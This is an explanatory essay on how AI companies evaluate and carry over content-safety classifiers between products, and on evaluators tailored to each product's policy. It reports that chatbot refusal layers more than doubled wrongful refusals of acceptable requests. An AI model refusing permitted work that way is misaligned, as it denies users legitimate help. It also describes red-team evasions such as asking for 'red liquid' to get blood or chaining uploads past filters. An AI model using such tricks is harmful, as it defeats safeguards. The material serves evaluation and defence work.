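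The first safeguard to carry over between OpenAI's image products was the filtering of training data. In a post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI explains that it reused GLIDE's method to remove violent and sexual images before training. The filters discarded about 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless, and reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". For DALL·E 2, the engineers compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight.

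OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a different remedy. DALL·E 3 kept an extended version of the filters, but OpenAI relaxed the broad ones and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual imagery, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. Adding filters alone would not have fixed that bias, so inheriting a safeguard can also mean loosening it.

OpenAI built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT and used the Moderation API to screen the messages between ChatGPT and its users. Testers soon found ways around it using what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as asking for "red liquid" to get a picture of blood. A better text classifier would not solve this problem, because the harm is only in the picture.

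The text classifier also proved unreliable for labelling training images. To train a classifier for sexual images, OpenAI's engineers first labelled each image with the text classifier's verdict on its prompt. Many labels were wrong, since a prompt flagged as unsafe could still produce a safe image. On a difficult set of 64 sexual images, many with only a small offending area, the first classifier caught 1. Better training settings raised that to 7, and relabelling with the help of a Microsoft image classifier raised it to 24. Further cleaning, artificial training images with small offending patches, and a check of three parts of each picture brought the total to 50. Across these changes, the false positive rate on a separate test fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

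The engineers reused verdicts on prompts to judge pictures, but those verdicts were not accurate enough for that purpose. They discovered this because they had a test set of pictures.

In a second test, the results depended on where the prompts came from. GPT-4 wrote 500 requests for images of public figures, and OpenAI found no public figures in the images generated with the final safeguards. The team then tried 500 less explicit prompts from early users, which it had already identified as likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of these still produced them.

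### Video as frames and transcripts

Sora turned text, images or existing videos into clips of up to 20 seconds. The *Sora System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI applied older classifiers to video. Before generation, the classifier behind the Moderation API, which by then also handled images, checked the prompt and any upload. A language model rewrote the prompt to remove the names of public figures. After generation, image classifiers checked individual frames. The system scanned two frames per second for child safety, using classifiers that included the existing DALL·E one, and one frame per second for deceptive election content.

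Sora 2 also generated sound. Its safeguards transcribed the speech and ran the transcript through safety models, along with the prompt, the video frames, users' comments and a written description of the scene. Like Microsoft's audio pipeline, this converts a new medium into one that existing classifiers can process.

This solution requires few resources, but sampling can miss brief images. At two frames per second, a 20-second clip becomes 40 pictures, and an image that appears for a tenth of a second has about a one in five chance of being among them. Scanning more frames would catch more of these images but could create more false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, and one flagged frame is enough to block a video. It would block about a third of harmless 20-second clips if its errors on different frames were independent, but only 1% if it made the same errors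 on every frame of a clip. The real figure should be in between, since neighbouring frames look alike, but a threshold that suits single pictures may not suit video.

Some harms in video can be seen only across several frames. A still of a hand beside a face could come from a greeting or a slap. Transcripts also lose information because they leave out the sound of the voice. "I need you to send the money tonight" is an ordinary line in a drama, but it could be part of a fraud if the voice imitates the listener's daughter.

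To address part of this problem, OpenAI customised a GPT model for Sora that considered the prompt, any upload and the output together. This can catch harmful combinations of harmless parts, but not misuse that depends on what people do with a video afterwards. For example, OpenAI points out that a protest scene can be legitimate creative work until somebody presents it as footage of a real event.

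Red teamers tested more than 15,000 generations and found weaknesses specific to the new tools. They could upload the most worrying video that had got past the safeguards as the starting point for a worse one, reaching content that no single prompt would produce. They also found that prompts with medical settings could produce sexual content, until OpenAI added more safeguards. Early versions of DALL·E 3 had a similar weakness and produced nudity in medical contexts. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Sora team knew about the earlier problem or, if it did, whether it found that the earlier fix didn't work on video.

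### Photographs of real people

GPT-4o image generation let ChatGPT users upload a photograph and edit it. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to realistic photos of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise such photos. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it based this classifier on Sora's under-18 classifier.

The published results allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Sora's classifier correctly identified 1,555 of 1,589 realistic images of children (98%) and wrongly labelled 36 of 1,370 realistic adults (2.6%) as children. The new version identified 97% of photorealistic children but recognised only 77.6% of 919 photorealistic adults as adults. It failed to detect only 1% of photorealistic people, so it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children.

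The test images were different, and OpenAI had deliberately tuned the classifier to treat borderline cases as children, so the higher error rate for adults doesn't mean the classifier simply got worse. Still, a team that assumed the old rate would have expected to turn away about one adult in 40 instead of one in five. Reusing a safeguard responsibly requires testing it first, and OpenAI tested the adapted classifier on nearly 4,000 images before relying on it.

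A policy change can make an inherited safeguard wrong even if its accuracy stays the same. OpenAI had tried to stop the DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. With GPT-4o, it allowed depictions of adult public figures unless they opted out, and it became more permissive about some depictions of violence. A detector that recognised politicians perfectly would have worked well as a filter for DALL·E 3, but it would have blocked many pictures that the new policy allowed. Sora 2 blocked public figures again in videos generated from text.

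To test the whole safety stack, OpenAI used three sets of prompts. External red teamers held thousands of adversarial conversations, which OpenAI turned into an automated test. A program generated thousands more from the written policies, and a third set contained text prompts based on real-world scenarios. The addendum reports two measures. "Not_unsafe" is meant to show how often the system avoids output that breaks the rules, and "not_overrefuse" how often it avoids refusing an acceptable request. Here they are as failure rates:

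| Test prompts | Unsafe output, filters only | Unsafe output, with chatbot refusals | Wrongful refusal, filters only | Wrongful refusal, with chatbot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Adding layers of protection can increase wrongful refusals. On the human red-team prompts, letting the chatbot refuse requests as well cut unsafe output by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, wrongful refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On real-world scenarios, the extra layer made little difference to either measure. A company that inherits every old safeguard and keeps adding new ones should expect wrongful refusals to build up unless it also removes some safeguards.

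The real-world prompts had the highest rate of unsafe output, which is odd because red teamers choose their prompts to cause trouble. OpenAI doesn't explain this, but it could reflect a different mix of topics, so the three rows are better read separately. The addendum also breaks the results down by type of harm, using scores from an automated grader, but OpenAI doesn't report how often the grader agrees with people. One category, instructions for illegal activities, has a safety score of 0.999 from only 25 human-written examples, a number that a single pass over those examples can't produce.

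### Sora 2 before and after launch

Sora 2 added sound and a social app in which users could appear in each other's videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists the new safeguards. A feature called cameo let people consent to the use of their likeness, and OpenAI blocked other depictions of real people. It also restricted uploads of photos with realistic people and applied stricter standards to videos in the public feed than to videos users kept private.

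For its evaluation, OpenAI took thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming and ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It graded the resulting videos, and then checked which ones the safety stack would block. These are the failure rates:

| Category | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
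| Sexual content or adult nudity, no real likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Sexual content or adult nudity, real likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |

If the model made 1,000 violent videos that broke the rules, about 49 would get through. OpenAI gives no sample size for any category and doesn't say who or what graded the videos.

OpenAI uses the same names for the two underlying measures as in the GPT-4o addendum, but it defines "not_unsafe" differently. For Sora 2, it is the share of harmful videos that the safeguards block. For GPT-4o, OpenAI describes it as whether the system produces harmful output at all. Suppose 100 adversarial prompts lead to 20 harmful videos, and the safeguards block 16. The score would be 80% under the Sora 2 definition and 96% under the GPT-4o definition. Sora 2's score of 95.1% for violence therefore can't show whether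 its inherited safeguards worked better or worse than they had for GPT-4o.

Most of the table covers harms that OpenAI had already been filtering in DALL·E. It covers much less of what is new in the product. It includes a separate result for sexual content with a real person's likeness, but none for non-sexual videos of people who never consented, fake news reports, imitated voices, comments or the feed. OpenAI says that some deceptive content depends too much on context for classifiers to detect, and also relies on watermarks and user reports. That is reasonable, but low failure rates in this table are still weak evidence about the risks that set Sora 2 apart from its predecessors.

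By March 2026, OpenAI had changed both the product and its safeguards. *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that users could make videos from photos of family and friends if they stated that they had those people's consent. A classifier that checks photos for nudity can't verify that consent. OpenAI applied stricter rules to these videos than to the consent feature, which it had renamed "characters", and even stricter rules to images of children. It also blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists. OpenAI said it had tightened its image policies for Sora as a whole because of the greater realism, motion and sound.

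The Sora product was no longer available as of 26 April 2026, about five weeks after that post. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice.

### The same safeguards on two versions of one product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) says the product's safety stack had the same foundations as the previous version's. The card also contains the best test of inheritance in the series, because OpenAI ran the same stack on two modes of the generator. The standard mode responds directly, while the "thinking" mode reasons and uses tools first. An automated grader judged each image 10 times, and the consensus determined whether it was classed as harmful.

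| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Harmful images caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Harmful images caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Harmful images caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Harmful images that got through, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

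The last row shows that the two modes were equally safe overall on these prompts, but the safeguards missed 12.5% of harmful images in thinking mode and only 3.9% in standard mode. The overall results matched because the thinking model produced far fewer harmful images. OpenAI trained it to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, and the harmful images that remained were presumably harder to spot. If thinking mode had produced harmful images as often as standard mode, with the same miss rate, about 2.8% of all its images would have been harmful ones that the safeguards missed.

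So a classifier's error rate can triple between two modes of the same product, even with identical prompts and policies. The end-to-end result is the right figure for deciding whether to release the product, but not for deciding whether the next product can rely on the same classifier.

OpenAI also adapted its biological safety policy from text to images for Images 2.0, after an expert found that a few test images could help a novice make dangerous biological substances. It tested the monitor on 772 relevant images and reports that precision and recall (the share of harmful images caught) were comparable to those of its text systems, but gives no figures.

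For the next version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check that considers an uploaded image and the editing instructions together, since either can look harmless alone. OpenAI tested the two new models and Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts. Harmful images got through for 1.09% and 1.41% of prompts with the new models and 1.64% with the old one, but the differences were not statistically significant. The old model's own system card had reported a rate of about 0.9%, so a company that relied on that figure instead of retesting the old model would have concluded that its safeguards had become worse.

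## The case for building an evaluator for each product

OpenAI's safeguards worked less well in one mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 than in the other, even though both had the same policies. If the policies differ too, an evaluator can follow its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong answer. People who want a separate evaluator for each product think this happens often, because the same words can be harmful in one setting and harmless in another.

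Hanna Wallach holds a version of this view, even though Microsoft's shared framework grew out of her team's work. She told Microsoft Research that her applied scientists had struggled to find tests that met the company's needs. They found plenty of static datasets meant as multipurpose benchmarks, but many didn't clearly define what they measured, so the team doubted the results were valid and worried about what it would miss by relying on them. Many fairness tests measured bias or toxicity in general, which combined several distinct harms. If a chatbot's toxicity score rises after an update, its developers need to know whether it has started insulting users or stereotyping people, because the two problems may need different fixes. Wallach's team replaced the benchmarks, which was often no harder than adapting them.

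Her examples show why adapting them is hard. A chatbot shouldn't threaten violence, but it may describe violence when it recaps a film's plot. A user may tell a chatbot about being stereotyped, but the chatbot shouldn't claim to have been stereotyped itself. For example, a user can say "People assume I'm bad at maths because I'm a woman", and so can a character in a story the user asked for, but a chatbot that says it about itself is claiming an experience it never had. A classifier that reads only the sentence has to give all three uses the same label.

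### From a broad concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of a kind social scientists have worked on for decades. Political scientists, for example, measure democracy even though nobody can observe it directly and people disagree about what it means. Demeaning content poses similar problems. The paper adapts a four-level framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. The systematised concept is the precise definition a team chooses for its purpose, including which observable things count. Measurement instruments, such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, apply that definition. The measurements are the results.

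The paper's main example is text that demeans social groups. A team might decide to cover women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It would then look in fields such as social psychology and linguistics for patterns that mark demeaning text, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The count of each pattern in an output is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators measures how much demeaning text the output contains. The team would choose annotators and write guidelines for them only after settling all this.

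Here is how the four levels might look for the chatbot and the email summariser from earlier sections, if each team cares only about whether an output is demeaning at all:

| Level | Chatbot | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Text that demeans social groups | The same |
| Systematised concept | A reply likens a group to animals, objects or a disease, even in a quotation | A summary does so in its own voice, or attributes the comparison to somebody who didn't make it |
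| Instrument | Guidelines for labelling a reply, given the conversation | Guidelines for labelling a summary, given the original email |
| Measurement | Share of replies that meet the definition | Share of summaries that meet the definition |

The two products differ at the second level. The chatbot team can reasonably count quotations because a chatbot rarely needs to produce one unprompted, but a summariser often has to report what somebody wrote.

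Suppose Dave emails his manager to say that the migrant workers in the warehouse are vermin and that somebody should deal with them. The summary "Dave calls the migrant workers vermin" is accurate, and the manager needs to see it. The summary "Dave wants somebody to deal with the vermin in the warehouse" repeats the insult as if it were a fact, and the manager might think Dave means actual pests. The chatbot's evaluator would flag the first summary but probably pass the second, because the second doesn't mention a social group.

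Using a chatbot's definition of a defect to evaluate an email summariser can distort the defect rate, even if the evaluator always applies its guidelines correctly. If 30 of 1,000 summaries contain a demeaning comparison and 27 of those accurately report what an email said, the rate is 3% by the chatbot's definition and 0.3% by the summariser's, which doesn't count accurate reports as defects.

Wallach and colleagues think that AI researchers often skip the second level. They criticise StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, for going straight from a general description of a stereotype to test items. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for example about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype. A team that inherits such a benchmark can't check whether its definition of a stereotype suits their product, because nobody wrote down a precise one.

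Test inputs also depend on the product they came from. Wallach and colleagues point out that a team can't simply replay users' messages from one chatbot on a new one, because what people type depends on what the system has just told them. If the old chatbot misunderstood a question, the user's next message might be "No, I meant the other one", which makes no sense if the new chatbot answered correctly the first time. Simulated users avoid this problem, but the team then has to check that they behave like real ones.

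### What can stop being valid

An instrument is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues argue that validity always depends on context, so a team that uses an instrument somewhere new has to check its validity again. They describe seven kinds of validity, and the right-hand column below shows how each one applies to the chatbot's evaluator for demeaning text when a team reuses it unchanged on summaries.

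| Kind of validity | What the team checks | Likely result on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition, instrument and results look reasonable | Somebody who reads the flagged summaries soon notices that most are accurate reports |
| Content | Whether the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and whether the instrument matches the definition | The instrument still matches the old definition, but that definition ignores who made the insult |
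| Convergent | Whether scores resemble those from validated measures of the same or a similar concept | They differ from the labels of experts who also read the emails |
| Discriminant | Whether scores differ from measures of other concepts | They mostly track how hostile the emails are |
| Hypothesis | Whether scores confirm what people already know about the harm | Summaries that users complain about don't score higher than others |
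| Predictive | Whether scores predict related facts outside the definition | They still predict which emails mention a social group |
| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement | Engineers may "fix" summaries that were correct |

The evaluator could pass the predictive check and fail most of the others. Companies usually rely on agreement with human labels, which Wallach and colleagues consider a very narrow test of validity. If the summariser team gives its labellers the chatbot's guidelines, the labellers and the evaluator will both mark Dave's quoted insult as harmful. The evaluator could then agree perfectly with the labellers while producing a defect rate ten times too high. A fresh sample of human-labelled summaries therefore helps only if the labellers use a definition written for summaries.

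Consequential validity matters most once a company acts on the scores. If the team trains the summariser to lower its defect rate, the easiest way is to leave out insults. The measured rate will then improve, but the product will get worse because managers will no longer learn what Dave wrote. Wallach and colleagues give a similar example in which a company suppresses text that its evaluator flags as demeaning and ends up blocking advice for members of a social group who want to write about their own lives.

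### Why practitioners build their own tests

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) looked at whether other people had the same trouble with published tests as Wallach's team in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. Between June and August 2024, they interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems such as search engines and chatbots for representational harms. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or ignores its existence. Six of the interviewees worked for big technology companies, three for AI startups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a nonprofit.

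All 12 had rejected published instruments because they weren't specific enough, and five said they had been unable to use any. One needed tests of situations that arise at work, which existing chat tests didn't cover. Another found that many samples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model might have trained on the answers. Several also found the results hard to interpret. One said "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

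Some of the practitioners' reasons for not using existing instruments had nothing to do with accuracy. Security rules or data licences prevented them from using certain instruments, and some people built a new test because they had no time to search for an old one. None of them reported rejecting an instrument because it gave inconsistent results, though researchers have documented this problem in many instruments. Harvey and colleagues suspect that the practitioners had already rejected those instruments for other reasons. The lack of such reports also suggests that a team might build its own evaluator without checking whether it is any more consistent than existing ones.

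The interviews were about instruments from outside the company, and several of the complaints would apply less to an evaluator from another team in the same company. The summariser team wouldn't need a licence for the chatbot team's tests, could keep them out of the training data, and could ask a colleague what a definition meant. The complaint about specificity, the one all 12 shared, would still apply.

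The study can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 strangers but interviewed only one of them, and found their other participants through professional networks, social media and referrals. They acknowledge that the group is probably skewed towards people who had difficulties. The study also doesn't independently confirm Wallach's account, because she is a co-author and Harvey did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research.

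### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot covered 17 generative AI applications in 10 industries, each from a different organisation. Twelve were for staff and five were for customers or the public. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the 16 specialist testing firms that took part had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it.

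Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common (15 applications), and content safety came up for nine. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives examples of the measures that followed from these choices:

| Product | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
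| Changi Airport's chatbot | Refusing legitimate questions | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Standard Chartered's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy | Rates of invented and contradictory statements |
| Synapxe's health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for how well it blocks requests that break its policy |

Testers used off-the-shelf benchmarks for only five of the 17 applications. They simulated unusual situations for ten, wrote or collected data specific to the use case for nine, and red-teamed seven, often combining methods. LLM judges scored results for 13 applications and human reviewers for 14, or the reverse (the foundation's text and table differ). Finding or generating suitable test data was a challenge for 13 applications.

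Even a measure with a familiar name could mislead. A standard metric for summaries may give equal weight to every claim in the source. A summary of a colonoscopy report that gets 19 of 20 facts right but the number of polyps wrong would score 95%, but a doctor might consider it useless. The foundation also warns that some "faithfulness" metrics check whether the source supports an answer, while others check only that the source doesn't contradict it. The groundedness guidelines that Magooda and colleagues published in 2023 left room for the same confusion.

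The same firm, AIDX, tested two public-facing chatbots in the pilot, so they can be compared more closely. One was the health assistant from Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) reports that AIDX used about 500 test cases based on healthcare scenarios, another 750 for adversarial testing, and evaluators customised for healthcare. The other was Fourtitude's customer service chatbot for Malaysian utilities and public agencies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude supplied 68 prompts, mostly about race, religion and culture, from which AIDX generated 680 attacks. AIDX measured the share of these attacks that succeeded, and found that the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers depended on local norms and legal precedent.

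The health chatbot's scale would be hard to reuse for other products. It runs from 1, for fully complying with a request that breaks the rules, to 5, for refusing and steering the user towards something safe. A summariser could score 5 for refusing to summarise a friend's email about a drunken weekend and recommending a doctor, even though it should have summarised the email.

AIDX also found that an average score of 4.9 out of 5 could hide critical risks. If that were a plain average of 500 answers, 12 of them could have scored 1, the worst possible score, and the rest 5.

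AIDX concluded from the health chatbot that fixed or universal test sets were inadequate for real applications. According to the AI Verify Foundation's summary of a later industry event, one participant similarly said that companies can't "copy-paste" filters.

Still, the pilot supports product-specific evaluators more strongly for accuracy than for the harms that most harm evaluators cover. No public benchmark could contain the right answers to questions about a bank's internal documents. The exception was content safety in public-facing applications, for which testers did use off-the-shelf benchmarks. The AI Verify Foundation describes AIDX's tests of the health chatbot as "generic content safety benchmarks", although the case study emphasises how far AIDX adapted them. Both descriptions may be fair if AIDX used general categories with test cases specific to the chatbot.

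The foundation chose not to see any test results, so the pilot shows how practitioners prefer to test but doesn't show whether their tailored evaluators were more accurate. In the Fourtitude case, experts reviewed only high-risk responses with low safety scores, so they could correct false alarms but wouldn't find harmful responses that the evaluator had passed. The testing firms also have a commercial interest in tailored work, and one aim of the pilot was to help create a market for it.

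A fairer test would run two evaluators on a new product, one adapted from an older product and one built from scratch, and compare the results of both with human labels based on the new product's definition of harm. Neither the interviews nor the pilot included such a comparison.

### Sharing the method but not the instrument

Evaluating a single product can take less time than the eight months that Wallach's team spent on its original framework. Many of the Singapore tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. At that rate, testing the nearly 2,500 products and features that Microsoft reviewed in a year would have taken roughly 70 to 140 full-time staff, which a large company could afford. However, the Singapore tests were small and covered only selected risks. Most of the testing firms also had their own platforms already, so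 a company starting with nothing would need longer.

Computing for the health chatbot cost only about $221. Most of the cost is people's time, and small developers may not have the right people. Wallach and colleagues say that teams without the time or budget can use the four levels without consulting social scientists, although consulting them is probably a good idea when the stakes are high. That won't help a three-person startup much, because writing a good definition of demeaning content takes expertise. Singapore's new certification scheme is meant to help organisations find competent outside testers. The pilot and its successor programme had tested 30 applications by the time of GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*.

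If the chatbot and the summariser have separate evaluators, the company also can't compare their defect rates to decide which product to fix first. Participants in the pilot noticed this problem too, and some wanted standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. AIDX found its attack success rate for Fourtitude's chatbot hard to interpret without a baseline, so it ran the same tests on the underlying language model. This kind of comparison shows how much an application's safeguards add, but it doesn't rank one product against another.

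Advocates of separate evaluators can answer that a ranking is worthless if the evaluator's definition of a harm suits only one of the products. They are right about demeaning text in the example above, where the summariser's measured rate was ten times too high. But a company with 20 products has to decide which to work on first, and it can't do that with 20 percentages that aren't comparable.

Wallach's team rejected general benchmarks and then extended its own fairness framework to Bing Chat, which seems inconsistent. Her work with colleagues offers a way to reconcile the two, because teams can share a method without sharing the instruments it produces. Every product team can go through the same four levels, use the same software to run tests and check the same kinds of validity, while writing its own definition and guidelines. Wallach and colleagues also don't rule out reusing an instrument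 if someone shows it is valid enough for the new purpose.

Harvey and colleagues recommend designing instruments to be adaptable from the start. An instrument should consist of separate parts that other people can modify, and its designers should explain how changing each part could affect validity. The team that adapts it then has to validate the result. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that the more closely an instrument fits one product, the harder it will probably be to adapt to another.

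Testing firms already work in roughly this way. When AIDX tested a system that matches job candidates with vacancies, it used what the AI Verify Foundation calls a structured test library, with 5 dimensions and 20 categories. The Foundation's guidance for the programme that followed the pilot lists four common risks (hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts) alongside considerations that depend on the use case.

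On this reading, advocates of separate evaluators and advocates of a shared framework agree that the summariser team can keep the chatbot team's working process and testing software. They disagree about whether it can also keep the annotation guidelines and the validation result. Magooda and colleagues checked their evaluator against human labels for each harm, whereas Wallach and colleagues would check it again for each new context.

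The difference matters more for some harms than others. The practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble measuring other abstract or contested concepts, such as disinformation, but not directly observable things, such as whether a system generates phone numbers. A company could probably use one phone number detector for all its products, but each product would still need its own rule about when a phone number is allowed. For example, an email summariser should keep the number from a message that says "call me on this number when you land".

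## The case for one evaluator that reads each product's policy

If several products can share a phone number detector but need different rules about phone numbers, a company could keep the detector and give it each product's rules. The third view extends this idea to every kind of harm. The company gives one trained model the product's content policy along with the output to be judged, so changing a rule doesn't require retraining.

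LLM judges already work a bit like this. GPT-4, for example, read annotation guidelines when it labelled Bing Chat's answers, but Microsoft's team had to revise the guidelines repeatedly before its labels agreed well enough with the experts'. Supporters of the third view hope that a model trained to apply thousands of policies will apply a new one correctly with much less revision.

### One passage, two verdicts

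Suppose a company has a fiction-writing assistant and a tutor for children, and both produce the same passage: "Leo jumped off the garage roof into the pool. He came up laughing, and everybody cheered."

| | Fiction assistant | Children's tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant rule | F2: Characters may take risks and enjoy them. Flag only instructions that a reader could follow to hurt somebody. | T4: Flag text that makes a dangerous stunt look exciting, funny or admirable. |
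| Label | 0 (allowed) | 1 (violation) |
| Rule cited | None | T4 |
| Reason given | The passage doesn't explain how to do anything harmful | The cheering makes the jump look admirable |

The tutor's rule resembles one in the teen-safety policies that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* reproduces. The guide, which OpenAI wrote with the non-profit ROOST, also explains how to supply a policy. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which normally holds a model's standing instructions, and puts the passage in the user message. The model reasons about how the rules apply, then answers in the format the policy specifies, such as a single digit, or a label with the rule's identifier and a short reason. Other software then blocks the passage or counts it towards the defect rate. In the example, the model and the passage are the same for both products, and only the policy differs.

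An ordinary classifier would give the passage one score for dangerous activities, whichever product it came from. The company could set a low threshold for the tutor and a high one for the fiction assistant, which might be enough here. But changing the threshold only makes the same definition stricter or looser, so it can't allow a gruesome poisoning scene that teaches the reader nothing while blocking a calm one that gives usable instructions.

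### Llama Guard and somebody else's taxonomy

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model of this kind. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and the researchers used three quarters of them to train a small Llama 2 model. The model's input includes a numbered list of harm categories that describes what is and isn't acceptable in each. The conversation follows the list, and then an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name any categories violated.

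Meta's taxonomy had six categories. To find out whether the model could work with a different taxonomy, the researchers tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own. The scores summarise precision across all thresholds, as in OpenAI's study of its moderation classifier, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

| Evaluator | Score on OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard, not adapted | 0.837 |
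| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and 2–4 examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.856 |

Inan and colleagues conclude that adapting Llama Guard through its prompt is effective and inexpensive. With a few examples, it beat OpenAI's classifier on OpenAI's own test. However, supplying OpenAI's categories raised its score by only 0.010. Meta and OpenAI both prohibit things like hate and sexual content, so a model that ignored OpenAI's list would still be right most of the time. Llama Guard did worse when the researchers scored each category separately. It didn't distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which had no separate categories in Meta's taxonomy.

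Further training gave a clearer result on ToxicChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard trained on a fifth of the dataset's training examples did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them. Training on one taxonomy therefore reduced the labels needed for another by about 80%. This would save a company with many products a lot of labeling, although each product would still need some labels.

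### Stopping the model from memorising its categories

A model that sees the same six categories in every training example can learn to label talk of stealing cars "unsafe, category 3" without using the list at all. Inan and colleagues used three techniques to prevent this. In some examples, they removed a random selection of the categories that the conversation didn't violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers, so criminal planning might be category 3 in one example and category 1 in the next.

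The second technique does the most to make the label depend on the policy, because a conversation about stealing a car is unsafe only if the list mentions crime. Other developers vary different parts of the task. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, for instance, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) change the order in which Roblox's guard model gives its reasoning, label and category.

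Removing categories from the list teaches a model to ignore harms that aren't on it, but doesn't teach it to enforce rules unlike any it has seen, such as a shop's ban on offering discounts.

### Training on forty thousand policies

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One trained guard models on rules of that kind. They illustrate the need with Air Canada, which was held liable for refunds that its chatbot had wrongly offered to customers. No standard harm taxonomy has a category for refunds.

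The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 using language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Some rules prohibited an action, and others required one, such as giving every customer a survey link. Language models wrote a conversation for each policy, in which a business's chatbot either followed the rules or broke one. GPT-4o then labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules better than long lists. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder examples, and their labels agreed well with the automated ones (kappa 0.85).

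The model first learned from 80,000 labelled examples, half from the new dataset and half from conventional safety datasets. About a third included written reasoning. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model generated several answers to each example, and training favoured the better ones. After training, the model can give its verdict immediately or reason first.

The test set, DynaBench, contains 543 conversations based on scenarios that people wrote, and none of its rules appear in the training data. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision with recall and reach 100 only if both are perfect.

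| Model | DynaBench | Average on six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, immediate verdict | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, which DynaGuard-8B started from | 60.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's model, received each DynaBench policy as an extra category called "Policy Violations". It still missed most violations, although it did reasonably well on conventional harms. The difference seems to come from the training data. When Hoover and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model only on conventional safety data, its DynaBench score rose from 26.7 to 33.3. Training on the new policies instead raised it to 75.4. But the model trained on the new policies scored lower on a conventional benchmark (68.0 against 79.6), so the researchers mixed the two kinds of data.

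Reasoning added only 0.6 points on DynaBench, so little is lost by skipping it when verdicts need to be quick. But even with training, DynaGuard-8B often failed on some kinds of rule. It was wrong on 73% of the tests that required factual knowledge, 61% of those with multi-clause rules and 53% of those that involved counting. Random guessing would do better on all three if the labels were evenly split. DynaGuard-8B's error rate was only 1.4% on industry-specific policies and zero on the tests designed around long contexts.

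DynaGuard's developers also say that more work is needed on how people and other models should use its explanations, and they expect to have to update DynaGuard as new uses emerge. The need for updates is an important concession, because the third view promises that a new product will need only a new policy. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this need. It found that the 4-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard scored 75.5 on DynaBench but 59.3 on a different benchmark of policy violations.

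### OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard

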